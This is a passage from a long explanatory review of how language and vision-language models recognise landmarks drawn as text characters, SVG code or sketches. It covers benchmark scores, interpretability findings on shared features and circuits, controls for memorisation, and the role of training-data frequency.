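| DeepSeek-V3 (text only) | 35.9 | – | – |
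| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31.3 | 40.4 | 36.7 |

If GPT-5 either recognised a typed drawing or guessed at random, its score of 55.9% implies that it recognised about 41% of the drawings. It did far better with images. Adding the typed characters to the image lowered the scores of all four models that accept images.

Models did better on short drawings when given typed characters and on long drawings when given images. Jia and colleagues attribute this to short drawings having their distinctive details in consecutive characters, such as the few brackets and quotation marks that make a dog's face. A model can associate such a sequence with "dog" much as it associates "lattice" with the Eiffel Tower. A large drawing spreads these details over many lines, so the model has to work out which characters line up vertically.

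The researchers interpret the results of their own extra training in the same way. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on GPT-5's explanations of how the parts of a drawing add up to the answer. Its score rose from 28.3% to 35.7%, but they doubt that its grasp of two-dimensional shape improved. They think it learned to pick out memorised fragments and combine them.

*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 5,135 drawings from a public archive and also offered four answers. GPT-4o scored 80.3% with typed characters, nearly double its result on ASCIIEval, and 82.2% with images. The newer but smaller GPT-5-mini scored 62.0% with characters and 84.1% with images. Since GPT-4o took both tests, much of the difference between its scores on typed drawings must come from the questions. ASCIIEval uses similar wrong answers, which make it harder to guess from a partial impression, and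 removes words that could give a clue. A single score for typed drawings is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

*SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the drawing code of 300 real icons, sorted into easy, medium and hard by the number and complexity of their shapes. The models answered multiple-choice questions from the code alone. On questions about colours, shapes, positions and quantities, GPT-4o scored 82.7% for the easy icons, 35.5% for the medium ones and 42.2% for the hard ones. On questions about an icon's meaning or use, it scored lower for the easy icons (67.9%) but higher for the medium (56.6%) and hard ones (64.4%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same pattern, with 33.3% on the visible details of the hard icons and 71.1% on their meaning.

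Oddly, a model can answer questions about what an icon is for when it can't describe what is in it. A few characteristic shapes may suggest the meaning, as a few words suggest the Eiffel Tower. Or the right answer about meaning may often sound the most plausible even without the icon. Asking the same questions without the code would test this. In either case, naming a tower from its code would be weak evidence that the model has worked out the tower's layout.

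The most recent scores are for reading letters and digits rather than recognizing objects. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits, which a program drew in more than 50 styles. No model read a single string completely, either as characters or as an image. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave answers that were 39% similar to the true string when the input was characters and 55% similar when it was an image.

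A score of zero overstates the failure, because one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong. A model that read each letter correctly half the time would get an 11-letter string right about once in 2,000 attempts. But the low similarity scores confirm that the models misread much of the text, and they can't have memorised these strings. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

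### One feature for eyes in drawings, code and prose

Anthropic researchers Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) also examined how models process typed drawings in *Visual Features Across Modalities*. They had Claude draw smiling faces in text characters and in SVG, deleted every comment or label that could identify the subject, and recorded which features were active when Claude 3.5 Haiku processed the drawings. One feature was active on the eyes in both formats and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. In the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, features for eyes, nose and mouth responded both to the typed face and to SVG code for a dog.

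The character @ activates the eye feature only after earlier lines have begun to outline a head. In SVG, a small circle activates the feature only after a larger circle for the face. A fixed association between @ and "eye" can't explain this, because the character's effect depends on the drawing around it.

The order of the code also matters. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face, the feature stopped responding. This is partly unavoidable, since a token's activations draw only on earlier tokens, and the face hasn't appeared yet. Later shapes in SVG also cover earlier ones, so a filled face would hide eyes that come before it. A dog drawn by a person is a cleaner case because its nose and eyes don't overlap, so changing their order presumably left the picture the same. Its code had the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose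 after them.

So the features may depend on the typical order of the code as much as on the layout of the drawing. People and models often write code for a face in the order head, eyes, nose and mouth, and a rule such as "a small circle after two eyes is a nose" would work without any geometry. When Tarng and colleagues moved the dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. They leave open whether the collar's shape or its position was responsible. One could test whether a feature depends on layout by keeping the order of the code and changing only the coordinates, so that the eyes lie outside the head. If it does, it should stop responding.

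The researchers also turned down a feature that promotes the word "smile" while Sonnet 4.5 was writing code for a face in the style of a smiling example. The mouth became a frown, or a straight line at an intermediate strength. Turning down the same feature also changed the typed smile to a frown, and turning up a feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. These features clearly affect what the model draws, but the interventions are weaker evidence about how it recognises things, because features that promote a word worked better than features that respond to part of a drawing.

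Anthropic published these findings in informal updates and asked readers to treat them like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Tarng and colleagues haven't yet investigated how the features become active, or whether the model forms anything like a picture before it draws. They worked mainly with faces and animals. For the tower, the equivalent finding would be an arch feature that responds to the curve between the feet only after the legs have identified the drawing as a tower.

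### Memorised drawings and how to rule them out

If a model had memorised a famous drawing together with its caption, it could produce "Eiffel Tower" the way it produces the next line of a well-known poem, without computing which characters line up in columns.

Bayani (2023), in *Testing the Depth of ChatGPT's Comprehension via Cross-Modal Tasks Based on ASCII-Art*, raised this worry about an earlier experiment in which people identified 94% of 50 typed drawings and ChatGPT identified 8%. The drawings came from an archive that had been online for at least four years before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT could have identified even that 8% from memory. Bayani instead tested GPT-3.5 on diagrams of boxes, altered in ways that are standard in tests of vision systems. The same doubt applies to ASCIIEval and ASCIIBench, which both use drawings from public websites. Jia and colleagues removed drawings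 that were too similar to one another, but this doesn't exclude drawings that were in a model's training data.

The safest control is a new drawing that has never been online. Researchers can also alter an existing drawing, either by changing the string while keeping the tower recognisable to people, or by leaving most of the string unchanged but altering enough that people no longer see the tower.

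| Change | What a person sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Add three spaces to the start of every line | The same tower, further right | Different tokens at the start of each line |
| Replace every X with # | The same outline | Different tokens in the lattice |
| Shuffle the lines | No tower | The same lines in another order |
| Shuffle the strokes in drawing code | The same tower, if no stroke covers another | The same strokes in another order |
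| Delete names and comments from the code | The same tower | No written clue to the name |
| Swap coordinates between strokes | No tower | The same commands and numbers, recombined |

A model that works from the shape should keep naming the Eiffel Tower as the drawing is altered, until a person would no longer recognize it. If the model still names the tower after someone has shuffled the lines of text, it is probably responding to fragments of the string.

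Mirroring is another common control, but it fails for this landmark. The small tower above is symmetrical, so reversing each line and swapping slashes and backslashes gives the same drawing. The Leaning Tower of Pisa would be a better subject.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. Adding three spaces to the start of each line changes the tokens and all the column counts, which could confuse even a model that works from the shape. A right answer on a new drawing rules out a memorised copy, but the model may still be choosing the most famous tower that roughly fits.

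Jia and colleagues tried a related change on LLaVA-1.6, a 34-billion-parameter model that also accepts images. They took 100 drawings that the model had identified correctly in all three formats and replaced a fifth of the tokens with spaces. The model still identified 84 from the typed characters, while people identified 94. This is weak evidence against exact memorisation, because the model's overall score with typed characters was only 28.6%, close to guessing. Many of the 100 right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a model that tends to pick a particular answer letter would repeat them however damaged the drawing was.

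### What text alone teaches about appearance

A model trained only on text has still processed many drawings, because typed pictures and SVG icons are text. It has also processed descriptions of what things look like. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), an MIT team led by Pratyusha Sharma and Tamar Rott Shaham tested what models learn from this material. They asked models to write code that draws an object or scene, to recognise one from code, and to improve their own drawings using only text.

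According to MIT's *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models* (2024), the models could draw things that they often failed to identify when people had drawn them. They could draw a row of bicycles or a car-shaped cake, and their drawings improved with each round of corrections. The researchers also trained a vision system only on such drawings, and it could recognise objects in real photographs.

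Recognising a drawing from its code is harder for a text predictor than producing one. To draw a bicycle, a model can start from the word and write the code that usually goes with it, but to recognise one, it has to work from whatever code someone else wrote. The models drew the same thing differently each time, which the researchers took as a hint of something like mental imagery. But the researchers couldn't trace where the models' visual knowledge came from, because they had no access to the training text.

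In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) solved that problem by training their own models, most of which had 3 billion parameters and learned from 30 billion tokens of text. They varied the kind of text, then connected each model to a vision encoder, gave all the models the same further training with images, and tested them on questions about pictures.

Text that describes the visual world helped, but a small amount was enough. Reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving the results until it made up about three quarters of the total. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. Average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures, and the researchers used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

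Han and colleagues conclude that training on text improves two separate abilities. One is reasoning that a model can apply to pictures, which improved in much the same way with three vision encoders. The other is perception, the ability to tell what is in a picture. The gain in perception came more from varied web text than from text on any particular subject, and perception depended more than reasoning did on the encoder and on later training with images. The evidence for this split is suggestive at best, since scores on the tasks that should belong together had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.33.

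If the split is right, text helps a chatbot reason about a tower in a picture more than it helps the chatbot recognise the tower. A chatbot reads a typed drawing without an image encoder to recognise the tower, which fits the large gap between typed and image input on ASCIIEval.

The finding that a little visual description is enough is an average over many tasks, so it can't hold for every fact about a particular building. For example, a text-trained model can't learn from general mathematics or code that Tokyo Tower is orange and white. It can learn this only from text that states the colours or code that draws the tower in them.

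## Landmarks sketched in images

An uploaded drawing of the Eiffel Tower, unlike one typed in text characters, reaches the language model through a vision encoder. A correct answer may therefore come from training on captioned pictures rather than from anything the language model learned from text.

### How captions attach a name to a shape

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a predecessor of the Gemma 4 models. Its vision encoder, SigLIP, also encodes a picture as 256 vectors, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. In a drawing that fills the picture, the mast might fit into one or two squares while the arch spreads over several, so the model has to combine information from across the picture to recognise the tower.

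The encoder learns to do this through contrastive training, the method of matching pictures to captions that CLIP's developers used. One network turns pictures into vectors and another does the same for captions. At each step the two networks process a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, and the penalty is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

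where $u_i$ is the vector for picture $i$ and $v_j$ is the vector for caption $j$, both scaled to length one so that their product is the cosine similarity. The small number $\tau$ magnifies differences between similarities. The fraction has the same form as the formula that gives a language model's next-token probabilities, except that the options are captions. CLIP averages this penalty with a matching one that picks the right picture for each caption, while SigLIP treats every combination of picture and caption as a separate yes-or-no question.

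Suppose a sketch has a similarity of 0.30 with "the Eiffel Tower", 0.28 with "Tokyo Tower" and 0.25 with "Blackpool Tower", and that $\tau$ is 0.01. The formula turns these figures into probabilities of 88%, 12% and less than 1%. If the sketch's actual caption were "Tokyo Tower", the penalty would be about 2.1, and training would adjust both networks to move the sketch's vector closer to that caption's. After enough examples, the vectors have to reflect the visual details that distinguish the two towers, as long as the captions distinguish them too.

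This is close to how word2vec learns to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones, and the ideal solution is nearly the same. For a given picture $x$, the real caption comes from the captions people write for such pictures, and the false ones are random. The best score for a caption $c$ therefore depends on how much more often it accompanies the picture than chance would predict:

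$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\tau} = \log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is the PMI of the picture and the caption, plus a constant. So contrastive training is a form of co-occurrence statistics in which one member of each pair is a picture.

A caption such as "the Eiffel Tower at sunset" names the tower but doesn't describe its shape, which is in the pixels. This weakens the claim that text alone explains how a chatbot recognises a sketch. The broader claim that recognition rests on learned associations could still be true, because the encoder can associate an outline with a name without any information about where the tower is or what holds it up.

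An encoder can also name many sketches without a chatbot. For *SEA*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected CommonSketch, a dataset of 23,100 sketches of 300 things. Twelve volunteers drew them on tablets and had 60 to 80 seconds for each. The researchers used a contrastively trained classifier, which compares a sketch's vector with the vectors for the class names, to measure how recognisable the sketches were. On average it gave the right class a probability of 0.86. In a separate set of sketches from a user study, three such classifiers named 79%, 91% and 94% correctly, and people named 95%.

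The figure of 0.86 is inflated because the volunteers had to redraw any sketch whose GPT-4o caption left out the right class. The average probability was 0.62 on TU-Berlin and 0.29 on QuickDraw, two older collections. Many QuickDraw sketches are unfinished because they come from a game that stopped as soon as the program guessed the answer.

Park and colleagues also used sketches that people had made under time limits. After four seconds of drawing, the sketches contained 22% of the parts people usually draw, and an encoder gave the right class an average probability of 0.17. After 32 seconds, these figures rose to 45% and 0.75. The six classes tested included hats and giraffes but no landmarks. Fewer than half of the usual parts were often enough for the encoder to find the name, so a rough tower with legs, an arch and a point could well be enough.

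The Eiffel Tower is also one of the classes in QuickDraw, which has been public for years and has about 144,000 sketches per class on average. A chatbot trained on these sketches may recognise a new drawing of the tower mostly because it resembles the many rough, labelled ones in its training data.

### From the encoder's vectors to an answer

The connector then passes the encoder's vectors to the language model. In O3SLM, a vision-language model that Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) trained specifically on sketches, the connector is a two-layer network that joins a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a language model trained on text. The researchers started from LLaVA-1.5, an existing model with the same three parts.

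The researchers first trained the model on 600,000 examples, each combining a photograph, a computer-made sketch of something in it and a written description. A further 215,000 examples taught it specific tasks. In one test, the model ranked 100 photographs by how well they matched a sketch, and five of them showed the same kind of object as the sketch. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters put a correct photograph first for 11% of the sketches, while random guessing would do so for 5%. After the extra training, the model did so for 65%.

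LLaVA-1.5's language model had already learned from a great deal of text about the objects in this test, so knowing about them wasn't enough. The extra training gave the model practice in linking sketches to photographs and words. Part of the gain may have come from learning the task itself, comparing two pictures and answering in a set format. Even so, the result is hard to explain if recognition depends on text alone.

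Researchers disagree about how early the image vectors represent a concept such as "tower" in a form the language model can use. Lee and colleagues found signs of "dog" in early layers, but Yang and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, features combining how something looks with what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, also found that the concept emerges late. They gave three models the same information as a picture and as text, then compared the activations at each layer. The image vectors slowly became more similar to the text vectors from layer to layer. By the time the similarity was high, the models had already passed information from the image vectors to later positions in the prompt.

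These findings are compatible if a model can represent a concept before that representation has the same format as a word's. Neither of Lee and colleagues' methods required an activation to resemble that of a written name. The encoder may produce vectors that already distinguish the Eiffel Tower from most other things, and later layers may then bring those vectors closer to the activations for the words "Eiffel Tower".

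If so, making those later activations available sooner should improve performance. Nikankin and colleagues copied the image activations from a late layer back into an early one and ran the model again. Accuracy on questions about pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text. They chose the pair of layers that worked best, which probably inflates the gain somewhat. When they did the same with text prompts, the improvement was smaller in 79% of cases, so extra computation doesn't seem to fully explain the gain.

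One of their five tasks presented landmarks by name or photograph and asked which country each was in. The task also included questions about people. Copying the activations back improved results on this task by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. The researchers suggest that the model may need more computation at the positions of the question to identify a particular person or place.

The language model then produces the name token by token, as it does for any text. If the picture fits two towers about equally well, the result can depend on which name the model has learned is more likely.

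### Naming a sketch and finding its parts

CommonSketch tests the ability to point out parts of a drawn object, such as a tower's arch, which people can usually do when they recognise the object. It is the only one of the three recent sketch benchmarks here that clearly includes landmarks, among them the Eiffel Tower, Big Ben, the Statue of Liberty, the Leaning Tower of Pisa and Stonehenge. GPT-4o suggested a list of parts for each class, people edited the lists, and annotators then marked which parts each sketch contained.

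GPT-4o's list for the Eiffel Tower has nine parts, including an antenna, arches, cross bracing, pillars and a spire. Tokyo Tower has most of these too, so identifying every part correctly might not be enough to tell the two towers apart.

Park and colleagues asked nine models which parts were present. The table shows five of those models. The rate of false reports is calculated from their published precision, recall and accuracy.

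| Model | Present parts found | Absent parts reported as present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | about 10% | 85.5% |
| Molmo | 95% | about 44% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78% | about 16% | 80.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82% | about 50% | 70.6% |
| PaliGemma2 | 81% | about 71% | 62.4% |

By the same figures, about 64% of the listed parts were present, so a model that always answered "present" would score the same. PaliGemma2 scores slightly lower. GPT-4o scores much higher, but it still gets about one part in seven wrong, even though the researchers had removed the sketches it failed to name correctly. Naming a sketch is therefore easier than checking which parts it contains.

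The annotators marked fur as present on an animal only if someone had drawn it, even when the real animal has fur. This makes these errors more informative, because a model that reports undrawn fur is probably relying on learned information about the animal. Park and colleagues don't give separate scores for landmarks, but they report that parts of structures were among the easier ones to identify.

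Counting and locating are harder still. Gupta and colleagues gave models a sketch and a photograph and asked how many times the sketched object appeared in the photograph. On photographs that mostly showed one kind of object, GPT-4o was right 33.6% of the time and O3SLM 44.0%. On busier photographs, where the task depends more on using the sketch to tell which object to count, they scored 16.4% and 31.7%. Some of the errors must come from counting rather than from recognising the sketch.

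When asked to draw boxes around objects, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 13.4% if the objects were named in text, but between 2.8% and 4.2% if they were sketched, depending on the sketch collection. O3SLM scored 21.0% with names and between 14.6% and 21.3% with sketches, so training on sketches removed most of the difference. None of these tasks involved landmarks.

Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, studied where models attend in a sketch when asked about part of it. They used a collection of sketched objects with labelled parts and another of sketched scenes. The categories they name include coffee cups, aeroplanes and pigs, but no landmarks. For a question such as "Where is the handle of the coffee cup?", they ignored the model's answer and examined the attention from the question's last token to each part of the image. They combined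 the three attention heads that focused most on the image and marked the 20% of the image that received the most attention.

In the best of five open models, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the point of strongest attention fell inside the correct part in 46% of cases. For whole objects in scenes, the figure was 61%. CLIPSeg, a system trained to outline whatever a phrase describes, reached 56% for parts and 67% for whole objects.

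The model looks much better on a looser measure. Overlap is the area the marked region shares with the true one, divided by the area the two cover together. The marked region reached an overlap of at least 0.1 for 73% of the parts, but at least 0.5 for only 6%. Utintu and colleagues point out that a region of fixed size does well on the loose measure and badly on the strict one. The safest conclusion is that the model attends to roughly the right area but does not outline the part.

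They also tested whether the heads they had chosen affect the answers. LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a named part was on the left or right of a sketch, and it answered correctly 70% of the time, compared with 59% for always choosing the more common side. Switching off the three most frequently chosen heads reduced its preference for the correct side by 14%, while switching off three other heads in the same layers reduced it by about 1%. The share of correct answers hardly changed. These heads carry some information about location, but the model doesn't depend on them alone.

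In every model, the heads were concentrated in a narrow band of layers. The band was about 40% of the way through models built on Vicuna and between half and two thirds of the way through those built on DeepSeek's language model. The researchers attribute this difference to the language model, but the two groups also use different vision encoders, which could equally explain it.

The models' answers about missing parts are more worrying. When Utintu and colleagues asked a model about parts that belong to other kinds of object, it never said that a part was missing. One answer was "The bell of the airplane is located at the top of the wing." A model like this would probably also give a location for the clock on a sketch of the Eiffel Tower. In that case, a fluent description of where the arch is would be no evidence that the drawing has an arch.

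### Features that respond to names and pictures

If a model has a single representation of a landmark, some of the same features should respond to both its name and its picture. The best-known example is from Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton and colleagues split the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and to photographs of it. The researchers had found the features using text alone, so they hadn't trained this one to respond to photographs.

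They then held the feature at ten times its highest normal value. When they asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also briefly let the public try a version with the feature turned up, which mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. These experiments established that the feature affects what the model writes and isn't merely correlated with it.

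The feature is good evidence that words and photographs lead to a shared concept, as the eye feature is for character art and code. It is weaker evidence of a world model, because a feature that meant only "the topic is the Golden Gate Bridge" would respond to the same inputs and make the model's answers return to the bridge in the same way. To count as part of a map, the feature would have to be connected to the bridge's location in a way that also works for other landmarks.

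Yang and colleagues changed Gemma 3's answer about a picture by altering its internal features. They replaced part of each layer with a substitute network that computes nearly the same thing from a small number of features, then traced how features in earlier layers contributed to those in later ones. Given a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", they turned down the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and turned on features they had found for Earth. The later features and the final answer changed to ones associated with Earth.

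This goes further than amplifying one feature, because several associated features changed together. For landmarks, one could replace the features for the Eiffel Tower with those for Tokyo Tower while the model processes the same drawing. If the model's answers about the city, colour and height all changed with the name, the model would be connecting the drawing to its other knowledge through a common representation. But those answers could still come from associations with the name "Tokyo Tower", so the test would also need questions whose answers don't appear in any text.

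Some features in Gemma 3 reflect appearance more than meaning. High layers responded similarly to sea otters, seals and beavers, which look alike but belong to different groups of animals. The picture of Mars, which contained no shuttle, also activated a feature for space shuttles. The three lattice towers might share visual features that remain active after the model has selected a name. If so, a chatbot could use those features to answer a follow-up question about what else the drawing might be.

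The evidence from Yang and colleagues has important limits. They studied one model, relied on people to group and label its features, and judged most interventions by looking at individual cases. The substitute network only approximates the original, and they often couldn't tell which part of a picture a feature responded to.

Nikankin and colleagues compared the whole circuits a model uses for pictures and for equivalent text. A circuit is the smallest set of components that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. They split each circuit into three parts, which process the picture or text, the question, and the last position before the answer. Overall, the picture and text circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero for the picture or text, 12% for the question and 38% for the last position.

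Different components can do the same job, so the researchers also swapped parts of the circuits. Swapping the components for the question or the answer had little effect, even though the two sets were mostly different. But swapping those that process the picture or text reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components.

This suggests that the model processes a landmark's photograph and its name separately at first, then finds the country in much the same way. Because the later components are interchangeable, the circuits don't suggest that the model has separate knowledge of the world for pictures and for text. These results come from photographs, however, and line drawings might depend even more on the early components.

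### Withheld and altered pictures

The simplest way to find out whether a chatbot uses a drawing is to remove it. Lee and colleagues removed the pictures from ordinary test questions, and GLM-5.2 could still answer many of them. Utintu and colleagues applied the same control to sketches.

Nine models were each given a sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order someone had drawn the parts. The score was the length of the longest sequence shared by the model's order and the usual human order, as a fraction of the whole. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89, and GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each scored 0.85. The best open model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 0.84, while the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.66, about the same as a random order.

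The models agreed with people most closely on objects that people draw in a consistent order. More than 90% of the drawings of suitcases and coffee cups followed the usual order, compared with fewer than 40% of those of pigs and houses. Across the 25 categories, this consistency correlated with the models' scores at an average of 0.58, which might suggest that the models infer from the strokes how a person made the drawing.

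But when the researchers replaced the sketch with a blank image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 0.84, and with no image at all it scored 0.86. They made 18 comparisons between the real sketch and the controls, using Qwen and LLaVA-1.5. None favoured the real sketch, and one significantly favoured having no image, about as many significant results as chance would produce. LLaVA-1.5 showed no skill at the task, so the conclusion rests mainly on Qwen.

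Two further tests gave the same result. When a person had drawn the parts in an unusual order, the models' answers did not reliably shift towards that order. When Qwen had to choose which of two orders belonged to a particular sketch, it was right about half the time, whether or not it was given the sketch. Utintu and colleagues conclude that the language model supplies the drawing order.

The instructions told the models to rely on visual evidence and to describe the evidence they used in a sentence, so Qwen had to give a visual reason for an order that didn't depend on the picture. A chatbot's explanation that it recognised the Eiffel Tower by its splayed legs is equally weak evidence of how it identified the landmark, because it could write that sentence about any drawing once it had the name.

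The prompt in this experiment contained the object's name, though, and naming a sketch is a different task. Without the drawing or a name, a chatbot can only guess which landmark someone has in mind. The control for the tower should therefore be the same question asked with sketches of different landmarks. A chatbot that doesn't use the pictures would give the same answers for all of them.

Altering a picture is a better test than removing it, because the altered picture and the model's existing knowledge point to different answers. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used pictures of familiar things with a detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes instead of three. The models often reported the usual number and averaged about 17% accuracy at counting. Newer models may do better, but the method still works for any landmark with a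 well-known shape.

Yang and colleagues traced a similar error in Gemma 3, which tends to count five fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. The vision encoder seems to produce vectors that emphasise "hand" in general, and the features for hands then strongly activate the features for "five". The features for "six" stay about as weak as those for unrelated numbers. The model has other features that can count things in a picture, but the association between hands and five outweighs them.

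The equivalent for the running example is a drawing of the Eiffel Tower with five legs. "The Eiffel Tower" would still be a reasonable answer, since a person would probably say the same and add that the drawing is wrong. The next question is how many legs the drawing has. If the chatbot answers "four", it is relying on what it learned about the real tower rather than on the drawing.

That answer could be a sensible guess for a system with poor vision. Suppose one in 1,000 drawings of the Eiffel Tower has five legs, and the encoder's vectors fit five legs 50 times better than four. The odds are still 999 to 50, or about 20 to 1, in favour of four. A researcher could separate poor vision from reliance on the name by drawing an unfamiliar water tower with the same five legs. If the model counts five legs on the water tower but four on the Eiffel Tower, the name has overridden what the encoder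 supplied.

Both explanations of landmark recognition predict this mistake equally well. Someone with an excellent mental model of the Eiffel Tower also expects four legs, and may not notice at a glance that a bad drawing shows a different number. The mistake is evidence that the chatbot doesn't check its knowledge of the tower closely enough against the picture, but we can't tell from it whether that knowledge is a structured model or a stored phrase about four legs.

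Look-alikes create the opposite difficulty because the same shape can have different right answers. Tianducheng, a housing development in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, has a replica of the Eiffel Tower about 108 metres tall, roughly a third the height of the original. A line drawing of the replica without its surroundings could pass for a drawing of the original. "The Eiffel Tower" would then be the best answer available, and more knowledge about the world would not improve it.

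The sketch becomes a useful test when it includes surroundings, such as tall apartment blocks and a shop sign in Chinese. A chatbot that matches only the outline will still answer "the Eiffel Tower" and place it in Paris, while one that combines the outline with the setting should at least mention a replica. Answering "Tianducheng", the Chinese development that has a replica, wouldn't prove that the chatbot has an internal map, because captions and articles about the development mention both the tower and China. Contrastive training may even make the right answer less likely, since many people also caption photographs of the replica "Eiffel Tower".

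A better test would use a sketch of the tower beside objects that give it an invented height, such as a row of houses that makes it 50 metres tall, in a town that has no replica. Because no caption links that combination to a name, the chatbot would have to recognise the shape, work out from the houses that the structure is too small to be the original, and conclude that it must be a copy.

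## Fame, frequency and the language of the training text

The Eiffel Tower is about the easiest landmark to use in a sketch test, because people have described, photographed and drawn it so often. If a chatbot names landmarks by clustering words, its accuracy should rise with the number of texts about a landmark. It should be much less accurate for a tower with an equally distinctive outline that few people have written about. It should also answer better in the language of the texts about a landmark than in other languages.

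A world model learned from the same texts would also be more accurate for famous landmarks. Suppose each text gives a landmark's position with a random error of about 100 km, and the model averages these positions. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so 100 texts would reduce it to about 10 km. A tower that nobody has described would be missing from the world model. We should therefore expect a link between fame and accuracy under either explanation.

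The two explanations differ more on which texts help. If a model relies on associations, its answer to "Which country is Blackpool Tower in?" depends mainly on how often the tower's name appears with "England" and closely related words. If it has a map, a text that places the tower 65 km north-west of Manchester helps just as much, even if it never mentions England.

### How often a fact has to appear

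The best-known study of frequency in text, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), predates current chatbots. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

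Questions about rare facts might be harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that lost many documents, which suggests that the documents caused the difference. People, by contrast, did best on questions with few relevant documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so this doesn't mean that people remember rare facts better.

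Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention the subject, and separately those that mention the answer. Among questions whose subject and answer rarely appear together, these counts no longer predicted accuracy. So a subject's fame doesn't seem to help if few texts connect the subject with the answer.

This is weaker evidence for associations over a map than it first appears, because nobody can work out Dante's birthplace from other facts, whereas a landmark's country follows from its position. A fairer experiment would remove only the texts that mention Blackpool Tower together with England or Britain, and keep those that relate it to Manchester or the Irish Sea. A model with a map should still be able to name the country.

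*NanoKnow* (2026) reports the same pattern in nanochat, a small open model whose training text is public. The model was more than twice as accurate when over 50 training documents contained the answer as when only one to five did. Giving it a relevant passage along with the question weakened the effect.

Training a model further on a few texts about an obscure landmark may not help it name the landmark much better. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes models that researchers trained further on updated facts. How often a fact's subject had appeared in the original training text best predicted whether a model learned the fact. Models learned facts about frequent subjects but soon lost them, and they learned very little about rare subjects.

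Frequency can also serve as a clue in its own right. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) compares the areas of 215 countries and territories with how often each appears in the training text of OLMo 2, an open language model. On logarithmic scales, the correlation $r$ is 0.62. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve on those scales, the more frequently mentioned of two countries is also the larger one with probability

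$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} \approx 0.71$$

A model could therefore get 71% of such comparisons right without any information about area. The same shortcut would fail for the towers, because Tokyo Tower is about three metres taller than the Eiffel Tower but people write about it much less.

### When one formula works for every landmark

A model could store each landmark's country as a separate fact, or it could apply roughly the same calculation to every landmark. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when the second happens. They took the activation $s$ for a subject, such as a musician, at a middle layer, and the activation $o$ from which the model produces the answer, such as an instrument. They then tested whether a single formula approximates the step from one to the other for every subject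 in the relation:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The table of weights $W$ measures how much each number in $o$ changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. To test whether the formula describes what the model does, the researchers used it to edit the subject's activation so that the answer would change, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. For a landmark, the equivalent would be editing the activation for the Eiffel Tower until the model places it in Japan.

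Across 24 relations, the success of these edits correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) appeared at all. Edits worked over 90% of the time once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This was true both early and late in training, so the number of examples seems to matter more than how far training has progressed.

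These thresholds are averages for whole relations, so Blackpool Tower doesn't necessarily have to appear with "England" 1,000 times before a model can name its country. Well-known landmarks might be enough to establish the formula, and it would then work for a less famous tower too, but the averages don't show whether this happens.

The researchers left out a relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. A model could have scored well by always answering Antarctica.

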